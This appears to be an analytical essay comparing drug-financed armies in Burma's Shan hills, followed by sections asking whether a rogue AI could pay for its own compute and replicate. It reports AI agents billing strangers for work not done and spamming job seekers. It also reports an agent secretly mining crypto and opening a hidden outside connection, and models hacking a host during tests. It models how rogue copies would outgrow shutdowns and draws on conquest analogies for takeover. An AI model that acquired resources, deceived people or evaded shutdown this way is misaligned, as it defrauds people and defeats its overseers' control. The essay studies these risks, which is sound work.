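The irregulars in Thailand had both opium money and Thai protection, and it is hard to tell from their history alone which mattered more. Four other armies sold drugs from the same hills, but their backing differed. Lo Hsing-han's militia had a licence from the Burmese government. Khun Sa built his largest army without state backing. The Communist Party of Burma had Chinese backing, and the United Wa State Army has had both drug money and Chinese help.

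Comparing these armies requires a clear definition of success, because an army can survive without land of its own, or hold land for decades without achieving its stated aims.

### Lo Hsing-han's licence to trade

Lo came from Kokang and led one of the Khakweyei, the Burmese government's opium-trading militias. His force soon lost most of its home district to the Burmese Communists. By the militia's count, 84,000 of Kokang's 152,000 people left and another 35,500 came under Communist rule. Lo's men moved into the hills around Lashio, where they claimed in the early 1970s to administer 630,000 people in 24 districts and said the government ran only the towns.

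The militia had about 4,000 soldiers and put its costs, including ammunition, at a little over 1.4 million kyat a month, or about 350 kyat per soldier. At the official rate of just over five kyat to the dollar, that was roughly $3 million a year, the price of 80 tons of opium at the $38 a kilogram that Washington paid for the irregulars' stock in 1972. All the militias together delivered 160 tons to the Thai border in that year's harvest months, so Lo's costs would have used up a large part of his sales. The real burden was probably lighter, because a dollar cost much more than five kyat on the black market. The militia was also asking for foreign aid in return for giving up opium, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its costs.

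It claimed to handle more than 70 percent of the opium from a large area that included the west bank of the Salween. The CIA estimated that the Kuomintang irregulars handled most of the Shan State's crop. These could both be true, because Lo's men carried opium to the Thai border, where the irregulars taxed it.

Like the other militia leaders, Lo bought weapons on the black markets of Laos and Thailand. He had managed to replace his home district, but he depended for sanctuary on the government's roads and towns, which he could use only while Rangoon allowed it. He lost that permission when Burma disbanded the militias in 1973, and he joined the Shan rebels. Within months, Thai police arrested him and Thailand handed him over to Burma. A Burmese court sentenced him to death for treason, but the government freed him in 1980.

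### Khun Sa's private army

Khun Sa lost the opium war of 1967, and two years later the Burmese arrested him for talking to Shan rebels. His militia dissolved. In 1973 some of his remaining followers kidnapped two Soviet doctors and exchanged them for his release the next year. By 1976 he had a new army and a base at Ban Hin Taek, on the Thai side of the border.

Refinery owners from Bangkok, Hong Kong and Taiwan paid Khun Sa to protect their laboratories, and he reportedly took a 40 percent tax on growing, refining and trafficking. He did not own most of the heroin that came out of his territory. Buchanan, drawing on later work by McCoy, puts his income from the trade at more than $200 million a year in the early 1990s. He then had about 20,000 soldiers and governed a base area of more than 10,000 people. If both estimates are right, he was earning about $10,000 a year for every soldier.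 He could buy whatever the region's arms dealers sold, reportedly including surface-to-air missiles from Laos.

Finding a sanctuary was harder for Khun Sa. Thailand tolerated him for some years, probably because his army, like the irregulars, kept more radical groups away from the border. After the Americans pressed for his removal, Thai troops with helicopter gunships drove him out of Ban Hin Taek in a four-day battle in January 1982. He rebuilt his army within about a year at Ho Mong, just inside Burma, where Burmese officers left him alone as long as he fought other rebels. In 1985 he merged his army with another Shan group to form the Mong Tai Army and gained control of about 240 kilometres of the border.

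In the 1990s traffickers opened routes through Yunnan that bypassed Khun Sa. American drug agents broke up his network of foreign brokers in 1994, and both the Burmese army and the Wa attacked him. In 1995 several thousand of his soldiers left, complaining that the drug profits went only to him.

Khun Sa surrendered in January 1996. According to Buchanan, the Burmese government gave him an amnesty, a secure house in Rangoon, medical care and business concessions, and refused to extradite him to the United States. A few thousand of his men fought on under other leaders. He had proclaimed an independent Shan State with himself as president, so his army clearly lost, though he did well out of the surrender personally.

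### The Communist Party of Burma and Chinese aid

The Communist Party of Burma (CPB) had fought the government since 1948, but China gave it very little at first. In the early 1950s, 143 Burmese Communists trekked to China for help and spent years in party schools in Sichuan without receiving arms or military training (Lintner, *The People's Republic of China and Burma*, 2017).

Chinese policy changed after Ne Win's coup of 1962. The CPB exiles began to survey routes into Burma, and China built asphalt roads from Kunming to several points on the border. Most of the exiles were intellectuals who had never fought, but Naw Seng, a Kachin rebel commander, had also retreated from Burma in 1950 with 200 to 300 followers. In January 1968, heavily armed CPB units crossed into north-eastern Burma. A year later they were operating in the Wa hills, where Tuan Shi-wen's caravans had been buying opium.

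Taiwan had attempted much the same thing in the other direction, but China had the great advantage of a road. According to Lintner, China gave the CPB more arms and ammunition than it gave any other Communist movement in Asia outside Indochina.

After Deng Xiaoping returned to power in 1978, China wanted better relations with Rangoon and sharply cut its aid to the Communist Party of Burma. The party held some of the best poppy land in the country, and it turned to taxing opium and the border trade for income. How much the opium brought in is uncertain, but the party kept its army and most of its north-eastern territory for another decade. It could draw on weapons China had already delivered, so opium did not have to replace all the lost aid.

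The Communist Party of Burma collapsed in 1989 because its soldiers mutinied. RANE's *The United Wa State Army's Uncertain Future* (2013) attributes the collapse to an internal rift and adds that Beijing withdrew support as part of its effort to restore ties with the Burmese government. The party's leaders went into exile in China.

The move to opium may have made the mutiny easier. Chinese aid reached the soldiers through the party leadership, while the opium came from hills where the local commanders had their own connections. Taipei's authority over the Third and Fifth Armies had faded in a similar way once it stopped paying them. But the CPB's leaders were mostly ageing Burmans commanding troops from the hill peoples, which would have caused resentment even without opium. No outside enemy had defeated the army, and many of the soldiers kept their weapons and land under new commanders.

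### The United Wa State Army

The largest group of mutineers became the United Wa State Army (UWSA). Some of its leaders had been small warlords in the Wa hills before the CPB recruited them. Modern Insurgent, a website about armed groups, reports that the Kuomintang had traded American arms to such warlords for opium. If so, the UWSA inherited the trade directly from the irregulars, but the website is weak evidence for deals made in the 1950s.

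The Burmese military government had just put down a nationwide uprising and had good reason to avoid another war. In 1989 it granted the Wa autonomy in practice in return for a ceasefire, and the Wa kept their weapons. Lo Hsing-han, by then a free man, helped to arrange the deal, according to the analyst David Scott Mathieson's critical review, in The Irrawaddy, of a popular history of the Wa. Four years later military intelligence officers arrested and tortured a Wa official, and the Wa leader threatened to march on Lashio to free him, a threat that no other army in these hills could have made so credibly.

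The UWSA's income came first from opium and heroin and then from methamphetamine. The Wa authorities banned poppy growing in their territory in 2005. Mathieson thinks the UWSA is still involved in drugs, probably as a major investor in large laboratories run by Chinese syndicates, but rejects the idea that it dominates the region's drug trade. Over the past two decades the UWSA has also gone into jade, tin mining and casinos. *Red Wa*, a report in the Thai newspaper The Nation, describes non-governmental organisations urging Thailand to get Wa mines closed because of toxic contamination in two rivers.

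The UWSA's weapons come mainly from China. Lintner wrote in 2017 that the army was better equipped, with Chinese-supplied arms, than the CPB had ever been. The journalist Denis D. Gray, quoted in Facts and Details' *Wa State in Myanmar*, says it has up to 30,000 soldiers, with Chinese-made heavy artillery, surface-to-air missiles and armed drones. (Burma's military government renamed the country Myanmar in 1989.) Gray also objects to calling the Wa territory a narco-state.

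Writers disagree about how much the Wa owe to Beijing. Lintner thinks China uses the UWSA as a "stick" against Myanmar while offering the government trade and investment. Frontier Myanmar's *The UWSA* likewise says that Wa autonomy grew more solid under Chinese patronage. Mathieson gives most of the credit to the Wa, with help from China and the Myanmar military. These views are compatible, since China also gave the CPB a great deal and the CPB still fell apart. But it seems unlikely that drug money alone could have bought heavy artillery, or persuaded Myanmar's army to leave the Wa in control of the border with China for 37 years.

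Even the UWSA may have trouble finding recruits. In January 2026 a Shan news agency reported accusations that the group was forcing young men in northern Shan State into military training, according to a digest by the Euro-Burma Office.

| Force | How long it survived | Territory | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMT irregulars | 1950 to the 1980s | A large base until 1961, then villages on Thai terms | Recover China: failed |
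| Lo Hsing-han's militia | Until 1973 | Hills around Lashio, with government permission | Defeat the Communists: failed |
| Khun Sa's last army | 1976 to 1996 | Border areas, with Thai and then Burmese tolerance | Shan independence: failed |
| Communist Party of Burma | 1948 to 1989 | North-eastern hills from 1968 | Take power in Burma: failed |
| United Wa State Army | 1989 to the present | Wa hills and land on the Thai border | Autonomy: achieved in practice |

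The UWSA is the only one of these armies that can plausibly claim to have won, and it had asked for the least. It did not want to overthrow the government or secede, so the government could survive granting its demands.

### Opium and methamphetamine in 2026

Opium production in Myanmar is far above its level in the irregulars' time, but below its peak. Buchanan puts the peak at about 2,500 tons a year in the late 1990s. In its *Myanmar Opium Survey 2025*, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that the latest season produced 1,010 tons, with a range of 822 to 1,340. The 1,010-ton estimate is nearly seven times the one for 1955. Shan State has 88 percent of the poppy fields.

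The civil war that followed the 2021 military coup has had mixed effects on the opium crop. Farmers planted 53,100 hectares in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before and the largest area since 2015. But the average yield fell by 13 percent, so the harvest hardly grew. UNODC suspects that fighting kept farmers from reaching better land and from buying fertiliser. Output remained below the 2023 peak, according to UNODC's World Drug Report for 2026.

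Growers received about $365 for a kilogram of dry opium in 2025, up from $131 in 2021. The price probably rose mainly because Afghan production fell by 95 percent after the Taliban banned poppy in 2022. The ban made Myanmar the largest known source of illegal opium, but Afghanistan seems to have regained the lead. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026), a United Nations news report from October, puts the 2026 Afghan harvest at just under 1,500 tons. Myanmar's harvest would have to have grown by almost half this year to match that.

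Most of the money is still made after the opium leaves the farm. UNODC values Myanmar's opiate economy at between $641 million and $1.05 billion. Farmers get about a third of that, and exports account for about three-fifths. An armed group that guards a road or a refinery therefore has access to more of the money than one that collects opium from villages. The same was true when the irregulars charged caravans at the Thai border.

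Methamphetamine has since become the larger business, at least by weight. Authorities in East and South-East Asia seized 236 tons of it in 2024, and a UNODC (2025) official singled out Shan State as the source of the unprecedented production. Seizures reached 349 tons in 2025, more than five times the amount a decade earlier, according to UNODC (2026). This is at least three times the weight of all the heroin that Myanmar may have exported that year. Seizures also depend on police effort, and not all of the methamphetamine came from Shan State, but policing alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

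A methamphetamine laboratory needs chemicals, people who know how to use them, and somebody to keep soldiers away, but no poppy fields, cool air or harvest season. In January 2026 the authorities dismantled sixteen laboratories in Shan State and found nearly 2.5 tons of crystal methamphetamine and 93 tons of chemicals, according to AsiaNews' *Booming drug trafficking and scam centres in Southeast Asia* (2026). An army that lives off such laboratories can do without the hill farmers on whom the irregulars depended, but it relies more on traders who can bring in chemicals by the ton, and therefore on open roads.

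Armed groups in northern Shan State have also been fighting over roads. In early 2026 the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, a Kokang force that also came out of the CPB mutiny, took the town of Kutkai from a former ally. ACLED, which tracks armed conflict, sees this as part of an attempt to control the trade route from Lashio to the Chinese border at Muse (*Recent territorial clashes within Myanmar's Brotherhood Alliance signal shift toward Beijing*). According to ISP-Myanmar's *Myanmar-China Border Trade Under MNDAA Control* (2026), by May the Kokang army held most of the main routes and border gates, and it and the UWSA effectively shared control of northern Shan State's border. Charging for passage has outlived the mule caravans, and it does not depend on opium, since much of the cargo on these roads is legal.

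### Do illegal goods make civil wars longer?

Five armies from the same hills are too few to settle whether contraband finance keeps armed groups alive. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) examined 128 civil wars fought between 1945 and 1999, each of which killed at least 1,000 people. Using published histories, he judged that rebels had relied heavily on contraband such as opium, coca or diamonds in 17 of them. He estimated that those 17 wars had a median length of 28.1 years, compared with 6.0 years for the others.

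That gap overstates the effect of contraband. Ten of the 17 wars were still going on, so Fearon had to estimate when they would end from the pattern of the rest. Other factors also affect how long wars last. Coups are usually over quickly, while wars between a regional minority and settlers from the majority tend to last a long time. After he allowed for four such factors, contraband multiplied the expected length of a war by about 2.6. A war with contraband and none of the other features had a predicted median of 19.8 years, compared with 7.7 for a war with none of them. Because there were so few cases, the 19.8-year figure could be anywhere from 10 to 39 years.

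Fearon explains the pattern with a model of bargaining. A government too weak to defeat rebels might offer them control of their region. But if it later recovers its strength, it will be tempted to take the region back. The rebels can foresee this, so they refuse the offer and keep fighting. Contraband makes a deal harder because it gives the rebels an income that offsets the cost of fighting, and because it makes the region more valuable to a government that wants it back. *Civil War Termination* (2013) adds that rebels usually disband after a peace deal, while countries that end a war with each other keep their armies. The UWSA avoided this problem by making peace without giving up its weapons.

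Fearon called his evidence on contraband tentative, with good reason. He found the link between contraband and long wars by sorting the wars by length and looking for what the long ones had in common, and he wrote that he should have set aside a third to a half of the cases to test it. He also suspected that causation could run the other way, because any rebel group that survives long enough may end up in the drug business.

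Among the armies in the Shan hills, opium came before long survival in one case and after it in another. Newspapers reported that the irregulars were dealing in opium within three months of their arrival. The CPB had been fighting for thirty years before it came to depend on the crop, though the two cases would look much the same in a table of civil wars.

The study also measures how long wars last rather than how well the rebels do. A war can continue for thirty years because nobody can find the last few hundred guerrillas in the forest.

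### Smugglers and tax collectors

Later researchers asked how rebels earn their money as well as whether they have it. *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (Conrad, Greene and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between extorting a share from the people who grow or mine a product and smuggling the product to market. Wars lasted significantly longer only when the rebels smuggled.

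Conrad and colleagues think this is because smugglers can move. A group that taxes a mine loses that income if it loses the mine, while a group with a smuggling network can change its route or its cargo. It can also use the network to bring back weapons. They draw on earlier research that distinguishes the power to hurt a government from the power to resist it. Smuggling increases the power to resist, so it helps rebels escape defeat but is unlikely to help them win.

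In 1961 the irregulars lost their base and the people they taxed there, but they still had mules, radios, buyers and a border to cross. Lo lost Kokang and carried on from Lashio, and Khun Sa crossed from Thailand into Burma in 1982. All three kept moving opium. The UWSA, by contrast, has stayed in one place longer than any of them and has taxed and mined what is there, with protection from neighbouring China that few armies have.

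A transit tax is harder to classify. The irregulars demanded money under threat, which is extortion, but they demanded it from traders on a smuggling route they could help to police. The lack of a clear effect for extortion in the data also doesn't prove that it has none.

Other research puts more emphasis on where wars happen. In *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, Halvard Buhaug, Scott Gates and Päivi Lujala start from a formula in which each side's chance of winning depends on its relative strength, and they find that location affects how long wars last. According to Conrad and colleagues, their results include longer wars near remote international borders and in places with gemstones or oil, and shorter ones where the rebels are strong. A strong rebel group can force concessions, as the Wa did in 1989. The Shan hills have poppies, a remote border and a weak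 government, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed to the length of the fighting there.

How an army treats the people it taxes may depend on how long it expects to stay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down does better by taking a regular share and protecting the people who produce it. He even has a reason to pay for roads or public order. If he takes 40 percent of all income, as Khun Sa reportedly did with drugs, a dollar spent on them pays for itself once it raises output by $2.50. This holds only if he expects to be there to collect. The irregulars plundered villages in Burma, when they hoped to leave for Yunnan and had reason to fear eviction, but they built roads and schools in Thailand, where they expected to stay.

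Easy money may also attract less committed soldiers. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, in *Inside Rebellion* (2007), compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. He argued that groups with money can recruit quickly by paying people, which attracts those who want a quick reward. Groups without money have to rely on shared beliefs and local ties, and their recruits, who join in the hope of benefits much later, tend to be more committed and less violent towards civilians. Khun Sa's army partly fits this argument, since it was rich and broke up under pressure. But the soldiers who left in 1995 included Shan nationalists who thought their leader cared too much about money. The UWSA has had plenty of drug money without breaking up, perhaps because most of its soldiers share a language and a homeland.

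Buchanan disputes that opium explains the rise of powerful strongmen at all. In his view, villagers accepted them largely because they offered protection from the Burmese army and other armed groups, and because they knew how to use local symbols and customs. (In 1969, the year of his arrest, Khun Sa gave medical equipment to the hospital in Lashio.) The number of armed bands partly supports him. At least 37 had appeared in Shan State by 1960, and perhaps more than 100 by the early 1970s. Many could have traded opium, yet very few grew into armies. An army of 20,000 with no government funding probably needed opium, but opium alone was far from enough to build one.

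### When a sponsor leaves

Studies disagree about whether foreign support lengthens or shortens wars. The economists Paul Collier, Anke Hoeffler and Måns Söderbom found in *On the Duration of Civil War* that military intervention on the rebels' side shortened wars. Conrad and colleagues cite other studies in which outside intervention often lengthened them. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as intervention. A foreign army that fights alongside rebels can help them win, while a few planeloads of rifles may only help them avoid defeat. Taiwan and the United States gave the irregulars the second kind of help.

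Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom also found that wars ended sooner when the prices of a country's main export commodities fell, which suggests that rebels find it harder to continue when they lose income. They compared three explanations for why rebels fight. Rebellion could be an investment that pays off after victory, a business that makes money during the war, or a mistake by people who are too optimistic about winning. Their evidence was consistent with the business and mistake explanations but not with the investment one. The irregulars seem to have moved from mistake to business. Li Mi expected Yunnan to rise in 1951, but by the late 1960s Tuan was doing little fighting and living comfortably in Chiang Mai on the proceeds of the war.

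An armed group that loses its sponsor can keep fighting if it finds another source of money. The Angolan rebel movement UNITA lost its American and South African backing around the end of the Cold War and paid for its army with diamonds. It fought for roughly another decade and held large parts of the country for some of that time. Government troops killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire within six weeks.

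The CPB lasted about as long after China cut its aid, and the irregulars lasted longer after Taiwan abandoned the Third and Fifth Armies. Each group had weapons left over from its sponsor and something valuable to sell. None of the three won. Two of them outlasted the causes their sponsors had armed them for, as the CPB's soldiers stayed in the field under new leaders and the irregulars went to work for Thailand.

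## Could a rogue AI pay its own way? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

Like the irregulars, a rogue AI, one that acts for its own ends outside the control of any developer or operator, would have expenses. The largest would probably be compute, the computer chips and running time it needs to operate, which its developer would no longer provide. It could rent compute with earned or stolen money, or steal the compute itself. Researchers have tested parts of this since 2023, lately with real money. So far, AI systems have become much better at copying themselves than at earning money.

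### Compute, accounts and people

A rogue AI's costs would depend on which model it ran on. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) were public or stolen, it could run on any machine powerful enough. If the weights stayed on the developer's servers, it would need a customer account, which the developer could close. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outsiders might detect an AI that had escaped human control. They note that a few cloud providers run the most capable models, and they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look. Odd bills and unusual purchases of compute could also reveal a rogue AI.

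A rogue AI would also need accounts with email services, payment companies and cloud providers, and some of these require a person. Running Unattended is a small online company that an AI runs in public, with $100 and sixty days to earn $10,000. A human set up its accounts, took the banking steps that an AI cannot legally take, and gave it a prepaid card. A rogue AI would have to pay or deceive somebody to do this.

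Cryptocurrency removes part of this problem. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that a program can hold it without a bank, and that authorities generally cannot freeze an account or reverse a payment. But many exchanges that convert it into ordinary money still check identities, and the issuers of stablecoins, which keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those coins. Marino and Juels think these controls have clear limits, since human criminals still launder money with cryptocurrency.

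AI agents can also lose money. One sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another into handing over $100,000. Such transfers are hard to reverse for the same reason the currency is hard to confiscate.

A rogue AI might earn its income from legal work, such as freelance programming, or from fraud, theft and extortion. It might also get lucky, as an agent called Terminal of Truths did when it promoted a joke currency in its wallet until its holdings were worth over $1 million. Much of the appeal was surely the novelty, so a thousand copies of the agent could not all have done the same.

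### From definition to demonstration

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, made this worry measurable in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They defined an AI as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it could make money, use money or other resources to get more compute, install and improve itself on new machines, and try something else when a plan failed. The shorter term, "autonomous replication", means an AI's ability to obtain money and compute and to run further copies of itself without human help.

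The definition did not require an AI to break out of its developer's control, because somebody might leak or steal the weights. Kinniment and colleagues were concerned that once an AI was outside that control and could run thousands of copies for years without supervision, it would be very hard to put a limit on the harm it might do.

In 2023, AI agents were a long way from being able to pay their own way. Researchers gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, twelve tasks that they considered easier than real self-replication, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. One agent, assigned to obtain a consenting student's password by sending a deceptive email, began by researching a different person with the same name. The agents also often failed to open accounts with web services.

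The UK government's AI Security Institute later broke replication down into smaller skills in a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests covered obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting the model up on new compute and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. This was a big advance on 2023, but the institute scored each skill separately, and an AI that fails at any one of them cannot replicate.

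In 2026, Air and colleagues and Anthropic each showed that AI models could carry out the whole copying process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle reported Anthropic's results in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Air and colleagues did not ask the models to earn anything.

In 2024, METR described the wider danger of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The large AI companies, however, were giving replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. A 2024 version of its policy reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication into a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release. Yet in October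 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from replicating on household devices.

### Seven businesses and no revenue

Bottleneck Labs tests AI agents on real business tasks, including whether they can make money. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent using that OpenAI model took over a live iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had $350 and unlimited use of the model. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left. It made several good changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The reported loss of $447 presumably includes about $350 for running the model.

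In a second trial, reported in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had earned anything. Almost all had chosen to sleep for most of the time, and the agent using Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent so much spam that somebody complained in a public thread. Qwen 3.8 sent email until its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

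The seven agents spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 worth of inference, the computation a model performs as it works. Inference came to roughly $133 a day per agent, so an agent that had to pay for it would have used up its $300 in a little over two days.

The trial probably understates how much fraud could bring in, because Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. If strangers had paid a little over three percent of the amount Qwen billed, that would have covered three days of inference at the average rate. But they could have disputed the payments, and the payment company would probably have closed the account, so an AI that supported itself this way would need a steady supply of new accounts.

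Three days is also very little time to build a business, and newer models may do better, but the few signs from longer efforts are not encouraging. Running Unattended had earned nothing by the end of its second day, when its AI operator recorded finding another AI with a similar product. That AI had been in business for about 200 days, and its website still showed no revenue. Anthropic let its model Claude manage an automated shop in its office for about a month in 2025, and described AI-run businesses as part of a "not-too-distant future".

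### When would the copies multiply?

An AI that covered its costs could survive, but it would need a profit to spread. Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. A new copy costs *k* dollars to start, and companies or police shut down a share *d* of all copies every day. If each copy spends its whole profit on starting new ones, it pays for (*r* − *c*)/*k* new copies a day. With *N* copies running, the daily change is:

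*N* × [(*r* − *c*)/*k* − *d*]

The number of copies grows only if (*r* − *c*)/*k* is greater than *d*. This means each copy has to earn more than *c* + *dk*, its running cost plus its share of the cost of replacing lost copies.

The $133 a day from the Bottleneck Labs trial can serve as *c*. It reflects the prices customers pay for leading models, and an AI that rented chips to run a smaller open model might pay much less. The other numbers are assumptions. If a new copy needs three days of compute before it starts to earn, *k* is about $400. If a copy lasts twenty days on average, *d* is 5 percent. Each copy then has to earn $153 a day to keep the number of copies steady.

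| Assumed earnings per copy per day | New copies each copy can fund per day | Daily change if 5% shut down | Daily change if 20% shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | 0.02 | −3% | −18% |
| $200 | 0.17 | +12% | −3% |
| $300 | 0.42 | +37% | +22% |

With 5 percent losses, the number of copies would double in about six days if each earned $200 a day, but halve in about three weeks at $140 a day. Any forecast of rogue AI numbers is fragile because such a small difference in earnings changes the outcome so much. If *r* is below *c*, as it was in both trials, a copy uses up its savings and stops even if nobody is looking for it.

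The formula assumes that shutdowns happen at a steady rate, which probably makes the AI's prospects look better than they are. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a cloud provider that learned to recognise one might close thousands of accounts on the same day. Even if losses averaged 5 percent, the AI could therefore face a serious risk of losing nearly everything at once.

Each copy would also earn less as the number of copies grew. If customers spend a fixed sum *R* per day on a certain kind of legal work and *N* copies share it equally, each copy earns *R*/*N*. Growth stops when *N* reaches *R*/(*c* + *dk*). On the assumptions above, a market worth $1 million a day would support about 6,500 copies if they had no competitors.

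The market in which AI agents buy services online is far smaller than that. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* values the use of 97,660 such services at $87,487 over the thirty days to 5 December 2026, which is less than a dollar each for the month. Even this is only the number of calls multiplied by the list price, so the money actually received may have been less. The whole market would have supported nineteen copies. (AIs can also sell to people, who have far more to spend.)

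Rogue AIs would also have to compete with AIs that people run legally. A legal operator does not lose copies to the police, so it profits at any price above *c*, while a rogue AI profits only above *c* + *dk*. Where customers don't care who does the work, the legal operator can undercut the rogue one by up to $20 a day in this example, and by more if enforcement improves. Legal work therefore looks like a poor long-term source of income for a rogue AI, even once AIs become good at business. By turning to crime, it would avoid legal competitors but still face human criminals who used the same models.

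### Compute that somebody else pays for

Theft changes the calculation. If an AI runs on stolen compute, *c* falls to almost nothing, and a very small income may be enough.

An AI agent has tried to make money on its developers' systems without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built for multi-step tasks such as planning a trip. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the agent tried to mine digital currency during training, which means earning it by doing computations for the currency's network. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had prompted it to do either. The behaviour set off internal security alarms, and the team tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training.

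The ROME incident is good evidence that an AI can take up a money-making activity that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that an AI could support itself. Axios does not report that the agent earned anything, spent money on compute, or started copies of itself. The agent was also still in training, so its developers could stop it.

An AI could behave this way without wanting independence. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who discussed a May 2026 METR report on rogue activity inside AI companies, points out that developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. Extra compute and money help with many problems. Marino and Juels likewise argue that money is useful to an AI with almost any goal. An AI that secretly used its developer's chips would not have to earn anything until the company noticed.

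Outside a company, stolen compute has serious drawbacks. Security experts told Live Science that copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would probably look suspicious on a monitored network (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). One of them said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs so many resources. A bigger model probably raises both *k* and *d* in the growth condition.

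Smaller models are easier to move. Anthropic expects self-copying AIs to spread slowly and to rely on widely available, poorly secured machines, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). It thinks they would be hard to shut down because they would have no central location, and it recommends preparing for a world in which they are "here to stay". Such an AI would need little money. But a model small enough to run on these machines would also be worse at earning money, so it might persist for years without being able to buy better hardware.

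### The forecast for November 2026

The scenario *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier and better-known scenario. In the newer one, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, some months after developers build the first model that can replicate and soon after a capable open model is released. About 100,000 are running by November, and about a million by early 2027. Of the 100,000, 70 percent concentrate on earning money and 20 percent on cyberwarfare. Most of the earners send some of their income to the people who launched them. The AIs count as rogue because nobody can control them any longer, even though many still follow their original instructions.

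By the end of November 2026 there was no confirmed case of an AI living independently on its own earnings. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that there had been no confirmed real-world loss of control against which to test their methods. They also thought that current systems had not fully shown the ability to escape and acquire resources, although the gap was closing quickly. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), published on 9 October, said that AI systems had broken into outside computers and out of containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical. On 18 November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that rogue agents could in future take over the internet.

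AI agents have carried out serious break-ins, but these agents were running in their developers' tests, so they did not have to pay for their own compute. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* recounts how two OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what were supposed to be secure tests. Many separate agents had coordinated with one another and called themselves a "swarm". Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed hacks by its own models.

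There could be some rogue AIs that nobody has confirmed. Bollinger and colleagues find that hardly anybody monitors AI systems between the laboratory test and everyday use, and an AI that depended on staying hidden would try not to attract attention. A handful might well have gone unnoticed, but 100,000 would be much harder to miss. At $133 a day each, they would spend more than $13 million a day on compute, or nearly $5 billion a year, and would have to get most of that money from customers or victims. Even if they ran on models that cost a tenth as much, somebody would probably have noticed.

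The growth condition helps explain why the forecast was so far off. Growing from one copy at the beginning of July to 100,000 at the end of November requires doubling about every nine days. With the costs and losses assumed above, each copy would need to earn about $184 a day throughout. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' September trial earned nothing. If people had launched a thousand copies at the start, the required growth would have been slower, but every copy would still have had to make a profit or steal its compute.

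The closest thing to a self-funding AI in the news of October and November relied on theft. On 26 October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a malicious AI agent was searching for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation. The agent most likely has a human owner who collects the proceeds, as mining malware normally does, which would make it a criminal's tool rather than a rogue AI in the strict sense. It resembles the most common type in *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an AI that people send out to make money for them. If its owner lost control of it, it would already have a source of income.

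## What the case says about AI without a home society

People who worry about an AI takeover often cite small armies that conquered large empires, usually the Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of the sixteenth century, as evidence that an AI could start with very little. The AI agents that researchers have tested so far could not conquer anyone, since they cannot even pay for their own compute. The Kuomintang irregulars are a useful contrast to the expeditions because they were also a small force in a foreign country, but their home society gradually stopped supporting them.

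### The conquest analogy

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) compares three conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and began his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to technology that was better but not vastly better, and to skill in strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI might need only similar advantages to take over.

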